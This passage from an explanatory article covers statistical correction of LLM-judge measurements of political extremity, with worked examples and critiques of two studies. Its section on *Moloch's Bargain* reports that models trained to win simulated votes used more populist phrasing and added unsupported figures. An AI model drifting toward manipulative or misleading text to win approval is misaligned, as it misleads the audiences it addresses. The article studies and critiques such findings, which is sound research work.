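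and every other text keeps the judge's score. Suppose the judge gives a text a 2, the coders give it a 3, and the text had a 4% chance of selection. Its new score is 2 + 1 / 0.04 = 27. A score that far off the scale makes no sense for a single text, but this text also stands in for similar ones that nobody coded, and averages over the whole collection come out right. A researcher could therefore code half of the texts that the judge rates as extreme and one in fifty of the rest.

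On 18 classification tasks from the social sciences, the method had little bias, and its intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. *Using Imperfect Surrogates* also warns that results can be sensitive to mistakes in the coders' labels.

Folding makes such mistakes more damaging, because random errors in either direction make centrist texts look extreme. If each coder's errors have a standard deviation of 1 point, a text that belongs at 0 gets an average extremity of 0.8 from a single coder. Averaging three coders' signed scores before folding still gives about 0.46. A judge corrected to match these scores will also overstate how extreme centrist texts are. Comparisons between two periods are less affected, because most of the bias cancels if both periods contain a similar share of centrist texts.

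Using the judge can also make an estimate less precise than the coded sample alone. This happens when the judge's scores have little to do with the coders', so that subtracting one from the other mostly adds noise. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by giving the judge a weight, λ:

corrected mean = coders' mean on the sample + λ × (judge's mean on all texts - judge's mean on the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the first formula, and setting it to 0 leaves out the judge's scores. The method estimates the best λ from the data, so λ will be close to 0 if the judge is useless.

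None of these methods produces a trustworthy score for a single text. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to produce one in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* by using a statistical model of the judge's errors. They assume that people and the judge respond to the same underlying quality, and that the judge also responds to features the researcher can list, such as length or sentiment. A few human ratings are enough to estimate how much each feature affects the judge's scores and to adjust every score. With six judges and two sets of chatbot answers, the adjusted scores matched people's ratings better than the raw ones did.

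This approach depends on a correct model of the errors. If party names affect an extremity judge's scores and the researcher hasn't listed them as a feature, that error can stay in the adjusted scores. A cautious researcher could adjust the individual scores this way and still use a random coded sample to correct the averages.

### From a rise of 0.4 to a rise of 0.7

In the earlier example of speeches before and after the election, suppose extremity runs from 0 to 10. In each period, coders score another 200 speeches, drawn at random from the same source as the 5,000, and the judge scores them too.

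| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's mean on 5,000 speeches | 2.1 | 2.5 | +0.4 |
| Judge's mean error on 200 coded speeches | -0.9 | -1.2 | -0.3 |
| Corrected mean | 3.0 | 3.7 | +0.7 |

The judge scores both periods too mild, but the later one more so, and it therefore hides almost half of the rise.

To find the uncertainty, suppose the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 2.0 and its errors one of 1.2. The variance of each corrected mean is

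2.0² / 5,000 + 1.2² / 200 = 0.0008 + 0.0072 = 0.0080

The two periods are independent, so the variance of the difference is 0.0160 and its standard error is about 0.126. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.25, so the 95% interval for the rise runs from about 0.45 to 0.95.

Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the coded speeches. Having the judge score a million speeches per period instead of 5,000 would reduce the margin only from 0.25 to 0.24, while coding 400 instead of 200 would reduce it to 0.18.

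A researcher who trusted the judge would have reported an interval from 0.32 to 0.48, which is much narrower than the corrected one and doesn't contain 0.7. Scoring more texts would have narrowed the interval further, but it would still have been centered on the same wrong number.

The judge is still useful. If the judge's errors are unrelated to its scores, the coders' scores have a standard deviation of about 2.3. The 200 coded speeches per period would then give an interval from 0.24 to 1.16 on their own, and matching the corrected estimate's precision without the judge would take about 680 coded speeches per period.

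*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb for this saving. The number of texts that need coding falls by roughly R², the share of the variation in the coders' scores that the judge's scores explain. Here R² is 0.74, so the rule predicts about 180 speeches instead of 680, close to the 200 in the example. A judge whose scores correlate at only 0.5 with the coders' has an R² of 0.25 and reduces the coding by about a quarter.

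Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) caution in *Validating LLMs in social science* that the improvements from such corrections tend to be small and are not guaranteed in a particular case. The rule of thumb shows why the gain in precision can be small. But an uncorrected estimate from a biased judge converges on the wrong answer, so the correction can be worth making even when it saves little coding.

The calculation also treats every speech as an independent observation, but speeches by the same politician resemble each other, and the judge's errors on them may too. A real study should therefore sample enough politicians as well as enough speeches, and calculate the interval using standard errors clustered by politician.

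### When the error differs between conditions

For any comparison between two groups of texts,

judged difference = true difference + (error in the second group - error in the first)

An error that is the same in both groups cancels, however large it is. Suppose the true rise is 0.7:

| | Error before | Error after | Judged rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge X | -2.0 | -2.0 | 0.7 |
| Judge Y | +0.2 | -0.2 | 0.3 |

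Judge Y is far more accurate on each group of texts, and its errors average to zero, but its scores show less than half of the rise. The judge with the smaller average error is therefore the wrong one for this comparison.

Unequal errors are common because whatever distorts a judge's scores often changes along with the texts. Compression alone produces the pattern in the worked example, since a judge that scores strong positions too mildly makes larger errors when positions become stronger. The error can also change if one side becomes ruder, if a chatbot's answers get longer after training, or if a party with a radical reputation wins more seats.

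The coded sample therefore has to cover each condition separately. If the researcher in the example had combined all 400 coded speeches and subtracted the pooled error of -1.05 from both means, the rise would have stayed at 0.4.

Applying the correction and accepting the wider interval is safer than skipping it when a test finds no significant difference between the two errors. With 50 coded speeches per period, a difference of 0.3 between the errors has a standard error of 0.24, so the test would usually miss it.

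### Training for votes and attention

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) report a change in political text between two conditions, as measured by a language model. They trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, social media posts from news articles, and sales pitches from product descriptions. GPT-4o mini simulated audiences that chose one text from each pair. In one version of the training, the models learned from the winning texts, and in the other they also learned to predict the audience's comments.

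Against the untrained models' speeches, the trained models' speeches won a share of simulated votes 2.4 to 4.9 percentage points above an even split. El and Zou then had GPT-4o answer yes-or-no questions about speeches for 1,024 candidates who had not appeared in the training. The populism question was whether a speech used charged populist language, with phrases such as "take back" as examples.

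| | Before training | Trained on winning speeches | Also trained on comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, populist speeches | 26.7% | 30.0% | 29.9% |
| Llama, populist speeches | 23.0% | 24.5% | 25.0% |

The paper's summary reports a 4.9% gain in votes alongside a 12.5% increase in populist rhetoric, but the first figure comes from Llama and the second from Qwen. Qwen's rate of populist rhetoric rose by 3.3 percentage points, which is 12.5% of its starting rate.

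To check GPT-4o, El and Zou labelled 20 texts by hand for each question, ten positive and ten negative. For populism, GPT-4o agreed with them on 18. This is encouraging, but even in a random sample of 20, two errors would be compatible with a true error rate anywhere from 1% to 32%. El and Zou also don't report errors separately for speeches from before and after training, so their check can't be used to correct the difference between the two. If GPT-4o and human coders disagree about one speech in ten, a correction accurate to within 3 percentage points would require coding about 900 speeches per condition by hand, so coders might as well read all 1,024.

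The reported margins of error come from running GPT-4o's check three times, so they don't measure how much the result depends on the choice of candidates. If the two sets of speeches were independent samples, the 95% interval for Qwen's rise would run from about -0.6 to 7.2 points. The true interval should be narrower because both sets cover the same candidates.

Chance is still an unlikely explanation for the populism result as a whole. The rate rose for both models under both kinds of training, and it rose again in all four comparisons when El and Zou repeated the experiment with a different simulated audience. But the same judge was given the same question each time, so a judging error that grows with training would also have recurred.

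The evidence on misleading text is weaker. Speeches and posts counted as disinformation if they contained numbers that weren't in the prompt, so the measure includes correct figures that the model added and misses false claims without numbers. In speeches, the disinformation rate rose from 5.7% to about 7% for Qwen and from 5.1% to 6.4% for Llama, but with the second audience the average change was zero. In social media posts, Qwen's rate rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, which is the 188.6% increase in the paper's summary, while Llama's fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

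None of this measures extremity. The populism question is about phrases rather than what the candidate wants to do. "Take back our town hall and open the library on Sundays" would probably count as populist, although the demand is mild. A yes-or-no answer also can't show whether a speech that was already populist became more so.

In one of El and Zou's examples, the speech calls the candidate a defender of the Constitution before training, and after training it says the candidate opposes an assault on the Constitution by the "radical progressive left". The second version is more hostile to opponents, but neither version proposes a policy.

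The study supports the narrower conclusion that training these two models to win simulated votes slightly increased the share of their speeches in which GPT-4o detected populist phrases. It remains unclear whether the positions also became more extreme. To help answer that from the same speeches, a judge could score each one on a signed scale, and coders could score a random sample from before and after training.

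### Extremists by instruction

In *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) measure extreme behaviour without a judge. They simulate groups of 104 agents that all run on the same language model and exchange messages about an election, a financial crisis or an epidemic. Normally, five of the agents are instructed never to change their views and to answer every question with the lowest or highest score, 1 or 7. All agents rate themselves on questions such as how willing they are to share misinformation, and the researchers measure how far the average answer moves towards the extremists' answer.

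"Extreme" here means the end of a seven-point scale, whatever the scale measures. A 7 for intending to withdraw money from a bank is as extreme as a 7 for anti-establishment views. This definition is reasonable for studying stubborn minorities, but it has no political reference point, and nobody scores what the agents write.

In the election scenario, the average answer moved by about 2.8 to 2.9 points with GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus, but by only 0.9 points with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The average includes the five extremists, whose instructions alone account for about 0.2 points if they would otherwise have answered like everyone else. That is a small part of the larger shifts but more than a fifth of Claude's.

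A more serious problem is that the researchers did not run the same discussion without extremists. They measured the shift from a survey taken before the agents had exchanged any messages, so the shift includes any change caused by discussing the event itself. The financial-crisis results give some reason for concern, because the average answer moved by 2.80 points with one extremist and by 2.83 with ten. Chen and colleagues conclude that a single extremist produces nearly the full shift. This may be right, but the same pattern would appear if the discussion alone frightened the agents.

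The fourth scenario, a repeated prisoner's dilemma, does include a run without extremists, defined here as agents that always refuse to cooperate. With GPT-5.5, the share of cooperative moves fell from 95% without extremists to 83% with them. If all agents play equally often, the extremists' own moves account for about 5 of those 12 percentage points, and the rest comes from the other agents cooperating less.

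For an extremity study, it would be safer to average only the numbers chosen by the 99 ordinary agents and compare that average with the same agents' average in a discussion without extremists. A judge could then score the agents' messages to show whether their proposals had become more radical or they had only chosen higher numbers.

### What to disclose

Many published studies leave out the information that such checks require. Desai and colleagues searched eight leading social science journals for papers published from 2022 to September 2025 that used a language model's output as a measurement. They found 50 measurement tasks in 27 papers. For 29 of the tasks, the papers named the concept in a word or short phrase without defining it. Only four papers explained how they turned the model's output into a number or category.

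Eight tasks had no reported validation. For most of the others, the researchers compared the model's output with an existing measure, usually human labels, but several papers didn't report how well the labelers agreed with each other. Some samples were tiny, such as 50 posts out of 68,000. Desai and colleagues single out political extremism as a concept whose meaning varies between cultures.

They recommend that journals require researchers to report the definition, the full measurement procedure and the validation. For a finding about political extremity, a report should include:

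- the definition of extremity, with the reference point, country and year, and whether folding came before or after averaging
- the full prompt and rubric, the amount of text scored at a time, and whether the judge saw the names of authors or parties
- the exact model version, dates, provider and settings, the number of runs, and the rule for turning output into scores
- the share of refusals and "NA" answers in each condition and on each side of the spectrum
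- the coders' training, the way the researcher drew the coded sample, and the agreement between coders on both signed and folded scores
- the judge's average error and its spread in each condition, with left-wing and right-wing texts shown separately
- the finding before and after correction, with a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from the coded sample
- the finding from each judge on its own, if there was a panel, and the texts on which the judges split
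- the anchor set results, if the judge model changed during the study
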